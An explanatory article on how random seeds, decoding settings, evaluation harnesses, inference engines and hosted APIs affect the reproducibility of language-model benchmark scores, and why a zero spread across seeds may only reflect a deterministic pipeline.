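# Random seeds and reproducibility in language-model benchmark scores: telling a deterministic pipeline from a robust result

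## What a seed does and what repeated runs are meant to show

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it answers correctly. Most models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same benchmark can produce different scores. Evaluators therefore often run a benchmark several times and report the mean score and the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean. They change the random seed between runs. The seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly whenever it starts from the same seed.

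*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes running each model three times on every benchmark with identical prompts and generation settings, changing only the seed. The developers repeated the runs because a single score can include chance variation, which may mislead when two models perform similarly. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs. The least steady benchmark, which had only 100 questions, had a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points.

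A small spread of this kind is reassuring, but a spread of zero may only mean that nothing in the evaluation depended on the seed. Readers easily mistake it for proof that the result is robust. To tell a robust result from one that the seed could not affect, they need to know where the evaluation uses random numbers.

### One question through the pipeline

The harness is the software that runs the benchmark. For each question, it builds a prompt from the question text, instructions and sometimes a few worked examples, called few-shot examples. It sends the prompt to an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which runs the model. Engines usually process several requests together, as a batch.

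The model receives the prompt as a series of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The engine converts scores into probabilities by the softmax formula,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

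where z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when it is low and flattens it when it is high. The first five columns below give Hydari and Iqbal's figures. The last adds the token that a random number of 0.75 would select.

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Choice for a draw of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | Token 1 |
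| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | Token 2 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | Token 3 |

Decoding chooses a token from such a distribution. A sampling decoder lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number from the pseudo-random generator, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. At temperature 1 the stretches end at 0.637, 0.839, 0.981 and 1, so a draw of 0.75 lands on token 2. If the run is repeated with the same seed, the generator returns 0.75 at this point again and the decoder picks the same token. Another seed might give 0.31, which lands on token 1.

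Runs with the same seed make the same random draws, but they produce the same text only if the token probabilities are also the same. The last column of the table shows that the token varies even though the draw is the same in all three rows.

Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token without a random draw, so a decoding seed has no effect. Evaluators usually request it by setting the temperature to 0, which engines treat as a special case because the sampling formula divides by the temperature.

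The engine appends the chosen token to the text and the model scores the vocabulary afresh, until the answer is complete. One different token early on can therefore change everything after it. The harness then extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with the key. The result is a per-item verdict, correct or incorrect, for that question in that run, and the average of the verdicts is the score. For open-ended answers a second language model may act as judge, and a judge that samples adds draws of its own. (The judges in *Jais 3* decoded greedily for this reason.)

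Some multiple-choice evaluations don't generate text. The harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option and picks the most likely one, so temperature has no effect. According to the *Entry Points* page of the documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source harness, the software ignores generation settings for these tasks.

In most models, a seed can affect the answering step only through the sampler, so greedy decoding removes its effect. *LoopCD* (2026) evaluates one exception, Huginn, which passes its internal state repeatedly through the same layers and starts that state from random noise. Different seeds therefore produce different sequences of internal states even with greedy decoding.

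### What "seed" can refer to in a results table

A caption that promises "mean over five seeds" leaves open which random process the seeds started. There are at least five candidates.

| Seed for | What it can vary | What it cannot vary |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting weights, order of the training data, and so the model itself | The benchmark questions |
| Few-shot selection | Which worked examples the prompt contains | The model; prompts without examples |
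| Question subset or order | Which questions the harness asks, or in what sequence | The model; for order alone, the set of questions |
| Decoding | Which tokens the sampler picks | The model and the questions; under greedy decoding, normally anything |
| Bootstrap resampling | The estimated error bar | Any answer, any verdict, or the score |

The bootstrap in the last row estimates uncertainty by drawing many random resamples from the existing verdicts and measuring how much their averages differ. Its seed doesn't affect the verdicts, so running it with five different seeds would give the same score five times for any model.

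Changing the training seed can move a score far more than changing the evaluation seed. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, trained a model with three training seeds, and the resulting versions scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When they kept one trained version and sampled its answers again with new evaluation seeds, the error was typically about 0.6 points on the larger benchmarks. They estimated that the variation between training seeds was roughly fifty times larger. An error bar based only on evaluation seeds therefore can't support a claim about a training method.

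Seed options control different things in different evaluation software. In lm-evaluation-harness, a single `--seed` option sets four random number generators, according to its *CLI Reference*: Python's, NumPy's, PyTorch's and one for selecting few-shot examples. Changing it may change the prompts, the sampling, both or neither. Inspect, the harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has one option for the model's seed and another for shuffling the questions. According to UK AISI's *Options* page, the model seed works only with six named providers and engines.

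### Five sources of variation in a score

**Question choice.** Benchmark questions stand in for a larger population of similar questions, and another 500 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. This uncertainty is item-sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates it from randomness in the answers by writing the score on question i as s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's average score on that question and ε_i is a random part with mean zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, builds on this with the law of total variance. For a model with score A on question x under prediction seed ε,

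Var[A] = Var_x[E_ε(A)] + E_x[Var_ε(A)].

The first term is the variance of the model's average score across questions, and the second is the variance between answers to the same question. When answers are deterministic, the second term is zero, but the first is not, as long as the model gets some questions right and others wrong. Running more seeds cannot reveal the first term, because every run uses the same questions.

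With sampling on, different seeds lead to different tokens and sometimes to different verdicts. Seed variance is the variance of the score across runs that differ only in the seed. Repeating a run with the same seed tests whether the result repeats, while changing the seed tests how much the result depends on it. Both are needed to see what a seed adds. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) includes both in its tests of a method for speeding up text generation, in which a fast component drafts tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Five runs with the same seed gave a standard deviation of zero in the acceptance rate, though the measured speed still fluctuated slightly. Five runs with different seeds varied more because the generated text differed.

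Run-to-run variation is the difference between runs that the evaluator meant to give identical settings, including the same seed. It can appear even under greedy decoding, because rounding in the model's arithmetic can depend on what else is in the batch. An engine that avoids this dependence is batch-invariant. Deshmukh and colleagues repeated a greedy evaluation with identical prompts and got different scores, which they traced to batching. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate elements on a computer screen, three greedy reruns on different GPUs each got exactly 278 out of 510 correct. Greedy decoding therefore does not guarantee a deterministic pipeline, meaning one that returns the same outputs whenever someone repeats it under the same conditions.

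A score depends on the configuration, which includes prompt wording, option order, answer extraction and the harness, and the seed controls none of these. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable configurations, all with greedy decoding. One model, gemma4-31b, scored 31% under one configuration and 89% under another. Configuration can also change without anyone choosing it. *Dating the Model* (2026) identifies one way this happens, which is that the current date is silently inserted into a system prompt.

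Training the same model twice produces two somewhat different models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed controlled the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the data, while decoding was greedy and the benchmark was fixed. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error that a 1,000-question benchmark implies. This variation matters for claims about a training recipe, but not for claims about one finished model.

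Several of these can contribute to a single small spread. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports three greedy runs of a vision-language model under different seeds, with standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. Greedy decoding has no random token draws for the seeds to change, so the spread presumably came from numerical effects. *VANTAGE-Bench* treats the small spread as evidence that the scores reproduce, but does not use it to compare models because the spread leaves out item-sampling error, which the paper considers the dominant uncertainty.

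### An invented result: 70.0 ± 0.0

Suppose an evaluator runs a 500-question benchmark with five different seeds. The model answers 350 questions correctly in each run, so the results table reads 70.0 ± 0.0. Results like this are fairly common. For comparison, in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the standard deviation across five decoding seeds on 600 school mathematics questions was 1.08 points in one configuration and 0.23 in another. The zero variation in the first example could have three explanations.

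The pipeline may have had no random step. If the decoder was greedy and the prompts and questions were the same each time, the evaluator in effect ran one experiment five times. Deshmukh and colleagues say that the zero spread of repeated greedy runs carries no information about the precision of the average. Such zeros can easily be included in a broader claim. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting a model's training data, repeats its experiments under three inference seeds and concludes that the findings are robust to inference randomness. It also notes that most methods of one type are deterministic and "yield zero variance". The conclusion holds trivially for those methods, so the informative evidence comes from the methods whose scores could vary with the seed.

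Another possibility is that a random step existed but the seed did not affect it. The decoder sampled, but every run started the random number generator from the same state, for instance because the harness never passed the evaluator's seed to the engine, which used a fixed default instead. Scores would also be identical if the harness stored the first run's responses and reused them. In this explanation, as in the previous one, the seed was inert, meaning that the evaluator set and logged it but it could not change the output. Scores can still vary with an inert seed. If a provider ignores the seed and samples freely, the table will present the resulting variation as an effect of the seeds.

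The remaining possibility is that the draws changed but the score stayed the same. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that produced five samples for each of 355 records at temperature 0.8. Each record received the same outcome in all five samples, and 343 of the 355 were correct. The untuned model under the same settings averaged 16.7% on a single sample, but 58.9% of records had at least one correct answer among five, so the sampling was clearly producing different answers. However, the prompt already stated the verdict the model was to give, so the experiment tested whether the model could consistently explain a known answer, not whether it could consistently find security flaws.

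Runs with different seeds can also get identical scores by chance. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trains small classifiers on the internal activations of language models, and in one row of its results all three training seeds give an accuracy of 0.625. Scores in the other six rows vary across seeds, so the seed evidently affected training. But every accuracy in the table matches a multiple of 1/48, which suggests that the test set is small enough for equal scores to occur easily. Similarly, the runs that scored 350 out of 500 could have answered different sets of 350 questions correctly.

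Only this last explanation bears on robustness, and then only on robustness to decoding draws. A result is robust to a particular change if it stays stable when that change actually reaches the system. The change has to be named, because a score can hold steady under new draws and fall sharply under a new prompt format. Parupudi counts a question as robust for a model when its verdict is the same under all 26 configurations. By that standard, no model in the study was robustly correct on more than 21.5% of the questions, even though decoding was greedy throughout. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) likewise states that its uncertainty estimates describe random decoding for a fixed trained model on a fixed benchmark, and do not cover other training runs or a different set of problems.

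## How to trace a seed from the command line to the sampler

A seed typed on a command line passes through several programs before it reaches the sampler. The harness reads it first. A client library then sends the harness's call as a network request, a gateway may forward that request to one of several providers, and the inference engine initializes the random number generator that the sampler uses. Any of these programs can drop the seed, replace it with a default or use it for something else, often without an error message. When the invented benchmark returns 70.0 ± 0.0, the evaluator has to find out which of these programs the five seeds reached.

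### Settings that leave the seed nothing to do

It makes sense to start at the sampler and check whether it draws random numbers at all. Under greedy decoding it doesn't. In a study of 26 harness configurations, Parupudi generated answers at temperature 0 with a seed of 1234, and notes in the appendix that the temperature makes the seed inert. Parupudi set the seed anyway, so that anyone who later raises the temperature starts with a seeded run. The appendix also lists what the seed decides at every step that takes one, and the entry for generation is "nothing, since the temperature is 0".

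Two of the 26 configurations scored answers by likelihood, using the average log-probability per token of each option's text, so they had no sampling step for a seed to affect.

The same pipeline also used 1234 to seed the selection of benchmark questions and the bootstrap. Someone who changed it to 1235 everywhere would test the models on different questions and might wrongly attribute the resulting change in scores to decoding.

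A temperature above 0 doesn't guarantee that the random draw affects the output. Most engines also accept `top_p`, which keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as are needed to reach a given share of the probability. If that share is tiny, one token remains. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* recommends a `top_p` of 0.000001 for this purpose. Setting `top_k`, the maximum number of candidate tokens, to 1 has the same effect. A run at temperature 1 with either setting looks like sampling in the log but behaves like greedy decoding. The evaluator should therefore read all three values from the request that reached the engine rather than from the command line, because a benchmark's task file may contain its own generation settings.

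### The harness

Harnesses use random numbers for their own tasks, such as shuffling questions, and a `--seed` option may affect only those tasks. The four generators that lm-evaluation-harness seeds are all in its own process.

Whether the seed reaches the sampler depends on where the model runs. Hugging Face's Transformers library can run it inside the harness process. In that case, the library draws the tokens for a whole batch with PyTorch's `torch.multinomial` function, according to *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of how engines handle seeds when models train on their own output. This function uses PyTorch's generator, so the seed reaches the sampler. An engine in a separate process or on a server has its own generator, which the harness's four settings don't affect. The evaluator then has to look for a second seed, either among the arguments that start the engine or in the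 body of each request. If the number from the command line is in neither place, it has not reached the sampler.

An engine can also overwrite the harness's seed. vLLM normally runs its workers in separate processes, but evaluators sometimes switch this off to make its scheduling deterministic. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page warns that doing so changes the random state of the program that started the engine. Suppose five runs seed the harness with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, but each then starts vLLM in the same process with vLLM's default seed. Any random choices the harness makes afterwards, including which few-shot examples to use, will be the same in all five runs.

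Some harnesses make seeds easier to trace. MASEval's *Seeding for Reproducibility* page describes a system for AI agent benchmarks in which the evaluator supplies one global seed. The software hashes it with the task, the repetition and the component's name to give each component a separate seed. With global seed 0, for example, the agent in the first repetition of `task_1` gets the seed 778051139. The software records every derived seed in the results file. If the evaluator passes a seed to a component whose provider doesn't accept one, such as MASEval's Anthropic component, the software stops with an error.

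The `per_repetition` setting controls whether a component's seed changes between repetitions. MASEval suggests turning it off for baseline agents that should stay constant while experimental ones vary. If the provider honours the seed, the baseline's scores may then show no spread while the experimental agent's scores do. A reader of the results table could easily mistake this effect of the seeding rule for greater stability in the baseline.

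### Client libraries and gateways

A harness usually reaches a hosted model through a client library, whose parameters may differ from the provider's. On Google's developer forum, Ngyn_An asked in *Consistent Output Gemini, optimize parametter for reproducible* how to set a seed for Gemini through the OpenAI library. By August 2025, the developer had been told that this route did not support the argument and to use Google's own library instead. A new release may close such gaps, so the library's version belongs in the log.

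Gateways offer many providers' models through one interface, and they differ in how they handle a parameter that a model doesn't accept. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the gateway ignores `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k` for that model. An evaluator who requests temperature 0 gets an answer without an error, and the log records a setting that had no effect. According to LiteLLM's notes on GPT-6 Astra, older versions of that gateway forward the temperature unchanged and OpenAI rejects the request, so the evaluator learns of the problem before compiling any results.

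A gateway can also bypass earlier checks. MASEval's error applies to a direct connection to Anthropic, but its LiteLLM component passes the seed to whatever provider is behind the gateway. Because the harness can't identify that provider, the evaluator has to compare the request leaving the harness with the one leaving the gateway, if the gateway can log its outgoing requests.

A harness or gateway may store the model's answers and return them when the same request comes again, which saves money when a run crashes halfway. It recognises a repeated request by a key computed from the request's contents. If the key includes the seed, five runs with different seeds create five separate entries for each question. If the key omits the seed, or an earlier program has already removed the seed from the request, the last four runs reuse the first run's answers. The model then answers each question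 only once, so the spread in scores across seeds is exactly zero at any temperature.

Prompt caching reuses the computation for the opening part of a prompt, but the model still generates a new answer. A count of cached prompt tokens in a log is therefore not evidence of a replayed answer, whereas a repeated response identifier is. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference lists a unique identifier and a creation time for every completion, so two separate calls should never share an identifier.

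Identical text alone is weaker evidence. In *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, one developer reported that two Gemini calls almost two hours apart returned identical text in 20 of 24 fields, even though the calls contained different research notes, with different share prices and debt figures. A stored response would explain much of this, but four fields differed, and the report doesn't establish the cause.

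### What the engine does when no seed arrives

If the seed doesn't reach the engine, the engine uses a default. In vLLM V1, the current version, the default is 0. Each worker starts its generators from that number, so a new run can repeat the previous one even above temperature 0. According to vLLM's developers, users cannot leave the seed unset because features such as speculative decoding (a fast component drafts tokens for the main model to check) require several workers to sample the same outputs.

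This default is enough to produce the identical scores in the invented example. Suppose the evaluator samples at temperature 0.8, gives seeds 1 to 5 to a harness that doesn't pass them to the engine, and restarts the engine for every run. All five runs then begin from seed 0. If the engine also forms its batches in the same way each time, every run returns the same 350 correct answers. If the evaluator instead left one vLLM server running for all five runs, the scores would probably differ, because the random number generator would continue from its state at the end of the previous run. The table would then show a plausible spread even though seeds 1 to 5 still had no effect.

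Other engines have different defaults. SGLang's deterministic mode, enabled with a flag, defaults to a sampling seed of 42. By default, llama.cpp, which is popular for running models on personal computers, gets a new seed from the system's random source or clock. Five runs whose seeds never reach the engine would therefore tend to agree under vLLM and differ under llama.cpp.

A user of OpenVINO GenAI, Intel's inference library, found that changing the seed had no effect. The user asked a small Qwen model for a random number between 100,000 and 100 billion, ten times in a row, at temperature 2.0. A second script, which differed only in using the seed 494189156 instead of 1658945, returned the same ten answers in the same order. The user suspected that the library was ignoring the seed, but also considered that the sampler might always be choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding). Greedy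 decoding seems less likely, because it would normally have given the same answer ten times, and most of the ten answers were different. The pattern fits a sampler that drew random numbers throughout but started from the same state in every run. On a benchmark, such a fault would produce identical scores across seeds, even at a temperature where scores would be expected to vary.

An evaluator who runs the engine needs to check both the seed the engine starts with and the seed attached to each request. In vLLM, the request seed takes precedence. Liu and Han traced the code and found that each request with its own seed gets its own generator, while requests without one share a batched draw from the engine's generator. Changing only the engine's seed therefore has no effect if every request has a fixed seed.

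### How vLLM turns a seed into a token

The simplest sampler lays the probabilities end to end and makes one draw. vLLM uses a different procedure with the same result, because it avoids a delay between processor and graphics card. For every token v in the vocabulary it draws a number q_v from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and it picks the token with the largest ratio p_v / q_v, where p_v is the token's probability. This is the same as picking the smallest value of

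t_v = q_v / p_v,

which one can think of as token v's finishing time in a race. Likely tokens tend to finish early, and a small draw helps any token. The chance that token v is still running at time t is

P(t_v > t) = P(q_v > p_v t) = exp(−p_v t).

Token v wins at time t if it finishes then and every other token u is still running. Adding this up over all times gives

P(v wins) = ∫ p_v exp(−p_v t) · Π_{u≠v} exp(−p_u t) dt = ∫ p_v exp(−t) dt = p_v,

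with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. The exponents combine to −t because the probabilities sum to 1. Each token therefore wins exactly as often as its probability requires.

Liu and Han checked this account against real output. They rebuilt the draws that seed 42 produces and replayed 24 continuations from each of two models. Once they let the replay step back where it had diverged from the original text, the rebuilt draws predicted about 98% of the tokens. More tellingly, they predicted at least 97% of the tokens that were not the model's first choice, while draws from seed 43 predicted only 4% of those tokens.

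The draws in this procedure depend on the seed, the position in the answer and the token's number in the vocabulary, but not on the prompt. Two requests with the same seed and different prompts therefore apply the same draws to different probabilities. In this invented example, request A uses the four-token distribution from Hydari and Iqbal at temperature 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
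|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared draw q | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Request A, probability | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Request A, ratio | 0.53 | **1.35** | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Request B, probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Request B, ratio | 0.25 | **0.67** | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Token 2 wins both times, although request B gave it a probability of only 10%.

### One seed for a whole batch

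A seed that reaches the sampler can still cause a fault if every request gets the same one. In vLLM's offline interface, a program can pass a list of prompts with a single set of sampling parameters. If those parameters include a seed, every request starts a generator in the same state and gets the same random draws at the same token positions. vLLM changes the seed only between parallel samples of one request, which the caller asks for with the parameter `n`.

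Liu and Han measured the effect by sending a small Qwen model 64 requests at temperature 1, with 64 parallel samples per request, or 4,096 in all. They tested identical and different prompts, with one shared seed and with no seed, in two versions of vLLM.

| vLLM version | Prompts | Seed | Distinct outputs out of 4,096 | Samples sharing their first three words with another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
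| 0.5.4 | Identical | One shared | 64 | 100% |
| 0.10.2 | Identical | One shared | 166 | 99% |
| 0.5.4 | Different | One shared | 4,080 | 25% |
| 0.5.4 | Different | None | 4,085 | 9% |
| 0.10.2 | Different | One shared | 4,085 | 22% |
| 0.10.2 | Different | None | 4,084 | 9% |

With identical prompts, the older version returned the same 64 texts to all 64 requests. The newer version returned 102 more distinct texts, but these are hardly independent samples, because they appeared only when rounding differences within the batch made some copies diverge late in the text.

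Suppose an evaluator wants 64 answers to each benchmark question and submits each question 64 times as separate requests with the same seed. The 64 answers will be identical or nearly identical. Their average is then no more precise than a single answer, and the variation between answers to the same question appears to be zero. The problem is worst for measures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. With identical answers, pass@64 equals pass@1, and a model that would answer correctly in one attempt out of ten gets credit only if the single shared attempt succeeds. In vLLM, requesting the 64 answers as parallel samples of one request avoids this.

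A benchmark of 500 different questions, asked once each, is harder to judge. The middle rows of the table show that counting duplicates would reveal nothing, since a shared seed leaves almost every output distinct. For a fixed model each answer is also a correct random sample when taken alone, so the expected score doesn't change. The answers are no longer independent of one another, however. If a token with probability p has the draw x, it finishes at x / p, and it wins if all the others take longer. Averaged over their draws, the probability of that is

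w = exp(−x(1 − p) / p).

Suppose the model's first token on a multiple-choice test is its answer letter, and the letter B has a draw of 0.05 in that position. If the model gives B a probability of 30% on a question, the sampler will then choose B about 89% of the time. Every such question in the batch uses the same favourable draw, so the whole run leans towards B, and the next seed may make it lean towards D. The spread over five seeds therefore doesn't measure the independent randomness that most error formulas assume.

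The effect is easy to find in real text by comparing outputs at the same position. Liu and Han used the model StableLM-2-1.6B to generate 800 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia passages, using the same seed for every request. At one position, the token "in" appeared in 262 of them, compared with about 5 expected from its usual frequency. Depending on the model, 6% to 9% of continuations opened with the same three words as another continuation. With a separate seed for each request, at most 0.3% did.

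Their main experiment shows that shared draws can greatly reduce the variety of a model's text when that text is fed back into training. They fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own continuations, generated new ones with the resulting model, and repeated this for three generations. When every request in every generation used seed 42, the proportion of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15, and by the end the same nonsensical phrase appeared in all 800 texts they examined. The proportion stayed at 0.955 when all requests shared a seed that changed each generation, and at 0.998 when each request had its own seed, reused in every generation. The collapse therefore required a seed that was both shared across requests and repeated across generations. It also disappeared at temperature 0.7, and most of the training runs used only one starting seed, so the size of the effect is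 less certain than its cause.

An ordinary benchmark run involves no such training and cannot collapse in this way. But Liu and Han found the coding pattern behind the collapse in the sampling script that Kazdan and colleagues released with a 2025 paper on training with synthetic data. One of the released datasets contains 12,531 responses, of which only 907 are distinct. About three quarters of its rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each, close to the 64 copies that one call would create. Liu and Han caution that the recount can't separate copies made by the seed from text the model would have repeated anyway.

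An evaluator can fix this by giving each request its own seed, computed from the run, question and sample numbers. With 500 questions, the formula might be run × 1,000,000 + question × 1,000 + sample, so the second answer to question 127 in run 3 has the seed 3,127,002. The gaps between questions also keep these seeds from overlapping with the ones vLLM derives for parallel samples. The next table applies vLLM's rules to an evaluation that submits repeated samples as separate requests and restarts the engine for every run.

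| Seeds the evaluator sets | Draws for repeated samples of one question | Draws in five fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Different | Same, if the batches form in the same way |
| New engine seed for each run | Different | Different |
| New engine seed for each run, one fixed request seed | Same | Same |
| One request seed for the whole batch, new in each run | Same | Different |
| Separate seed for each request, new in each run | Different | Different |

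Only the second and fifth rows measure what readers normally expect from a "mean over five seeds". The fourth is the most misleading, because its score varies from run to run, as the evaluator expects.

### SGLang and parallel samples

SGLang lets the user attach a `sampling_seed` to a request. According to SGLang's documentation, this works with or without the deterministic mode, which adds a default seed of 42 and batch-invariant operations. With speculative decoding, however, a seed works only if the deterministic-mode flag is set.

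In SGLang's deterministic mode, a request without a seed uses the default seed, 42. A harness that sends such a request five times with the same question therefore gets the same answer each time. SGLang advises users who want varied but repeatable answers to put a different seed in each request.

Parallel samples need more care in SGLang than in vLLM. Liu and Han report that SGLang's deterministic mode gives all parallel samples of one request the same seed, and that a proposal to derive a separate seed for each was still open when they wrote. Asking for several samples within one request, which helps in vLLM, can therefore produce identical samples in SGLang. Separate requests with separate seeds work in both.

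*Server* (JohannesGaessler, 2024), an April 2024 code change to llama.cpp, corrected how the server handled seeds when it processed several requests at once, by giving each request its own random number generator. Results from older versions may depend on which requests ran at the same time, even if the log records a seed for every request, so tracing a seed means checking the engine's version number as well as its settings.

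### Hosted models

With a hosted model, the evaluator can't inspect the engine and has to rely on the provider's documentation. OpenAI's support for seeds has weakened since it introduced the parameter. Its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" for two models, along with a fingerprint that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. If the fingerprint changed, outputs might change too. OpenAI has since archived that recipe, and its current *Create chat completion* reference marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. The reference still describes the seed as a best effort without a guarantee, and its sample response, from GPT-6.2 Astra, contains no fingerprint.

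OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide still recommended using the seed and fingerprint together in June 2026, but its code examples use GPT-3.5, so the reference is the better guide to current models. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects, but a developer in the forum thread about the deprecation found no way to set a seed through it. This affects benchmarks that give the model tools, because GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can call tools only through Responses, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide.

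The same guide tells developers to remove `temperature` and `top_p` from requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, so nobody can request greedy decoding from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but an evaluator who uses it to control the temperature also turns off reasoning, so the resulting score applies to the model without reasoning.

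OpenAI notes that newer models reject the parameter `n`, which sets the number of answers per request, even with a value of 1. To get several answers from these models, a harness must send the question repeatedly. If the model still accepts a seed, using the same one every time requests the same answer each time.

Evaluators can control even fewer sampling settings with Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`, and some values return an error. For the preceding version on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page requires `temperature` to be 1.0 or absent and `top_p` to be 0.99 or absent, and a request may not contain both. The service does not support `top_k`. MASEval lists Anthropic as a provider without seed support, so five runs labelled with five seeds are just five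 repetitions, and rerunning "seed 3" will not reproduce the third result.

Google's own library accepts a seed for Gemini, and MASEval passes it in the generation settings. From this, the evaluator can conclude only that the seed left the harness by a supported route. The evaluator can't count on identical answers, since the providers that do describe their seeds attach caveats to them.

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, uses the same best-effort wording and adds that requests allowing longer outputs generally repeat less well, even with a seed. This would be expected if small differences in the probabilities occasionally change a token, because each additional token is another chance for a change. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a seed on a hosted service is weak evidence that anyone could reproduce their runs, even if the provider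 passes the seed all the way to the sampler.

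## Why scores can change when no token is sampled

Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, yet two runs of the same benchmark often produce different text. The model's scores for candidate tokens can differ slightly between runs, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

The differences come from rounding. A computer's sums depend on the order of the additions, and that order changes with the number of requests the inference engine is processing. On a shared server, that number depends on other people's requests.

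### A sum that depends on its order

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after every addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with three-digit decimal numbers. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a three-digit format rounds this to 1,250.

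In the same format, the order of addition matters. Suppose a program adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1,012. It can work from left to right, or add the numbers in two pairs and then add the two sums.

| Step | Left to right | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, stored as 1,000 | 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, stored as 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, stored as 1,000 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 3 | 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, stored as 1,000 | 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, stored as 1,010 |
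| Result | 1,000 | 1,010 |

Working from left to right loses every 4. In pairs, two of them combine into a number large enough to survive the rounding.

Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit binary format with 7 bits for the fraction. FP16, also 16-bit, has 10, and the 32-bit FP32 has 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in different orders. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.0. FP32 gives the same answer for both orders here, but its answer for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still depends on the order.

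### Why the order depends on other requests

Each layer of a language model computes many long sums. For instance, one number in the output of a matrix multiplication may be the sum of thousands of products. The GPU programs that carry out these operations are called kernels, and an operation usually has several kernels.

With a large batch, a GPU has enough separate sums to keep all its cores busy, so each core can add up a whole sum. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so software libraries often switch to a kernel that splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial results at the end. Splitting a sum this way can change its last digits, as in the table above.

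The engine builds its batches from whatever requests are waiting, so traffic affects the order of the additions. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the batch determines how many pieces the attention operation is split into and how several GPUs combine their results. If the opening of a prompt is already in the cache, the engine also groups the remaining additions differently than if it had computed the whole prompt at once.

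In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models, Verma (2026) compared greedy runs with and without prefix caching. Turning the cache on changed the generated text for 30% to 52% of prompts, depending on the model. An evaluator can run into this when repeating a benchmark on a server that still holds the first run's cache.

### Thread timing or batch size

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. Many explanations attribute this variation to additions that supposedly happen in that order. Yuan and colleagues, for example, write that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum.

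Thinking Machines Lab argues that the timing of GPU cores usually doesn't explain these changes. Timing matters if the cores add their results to a shared total as they finish, an operation called an atomic add. But the forward pass, which computes the scores for the next token from the model's input, normally contains no atomic adds. When Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bit-for-bit identical.

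He then multiplied only the first row of a matrix instead of all 2,048 rows together. The result for that row changed, even though mathematically it doesn't depend on the other rows. Running the comparison again gives the same discrepancy, so the kernel is deterministic but not batch-invariant. A server that receives the same requests in the same batches will return the same outputs, but a user doesn't control other people's requests and so sees the answers vary.

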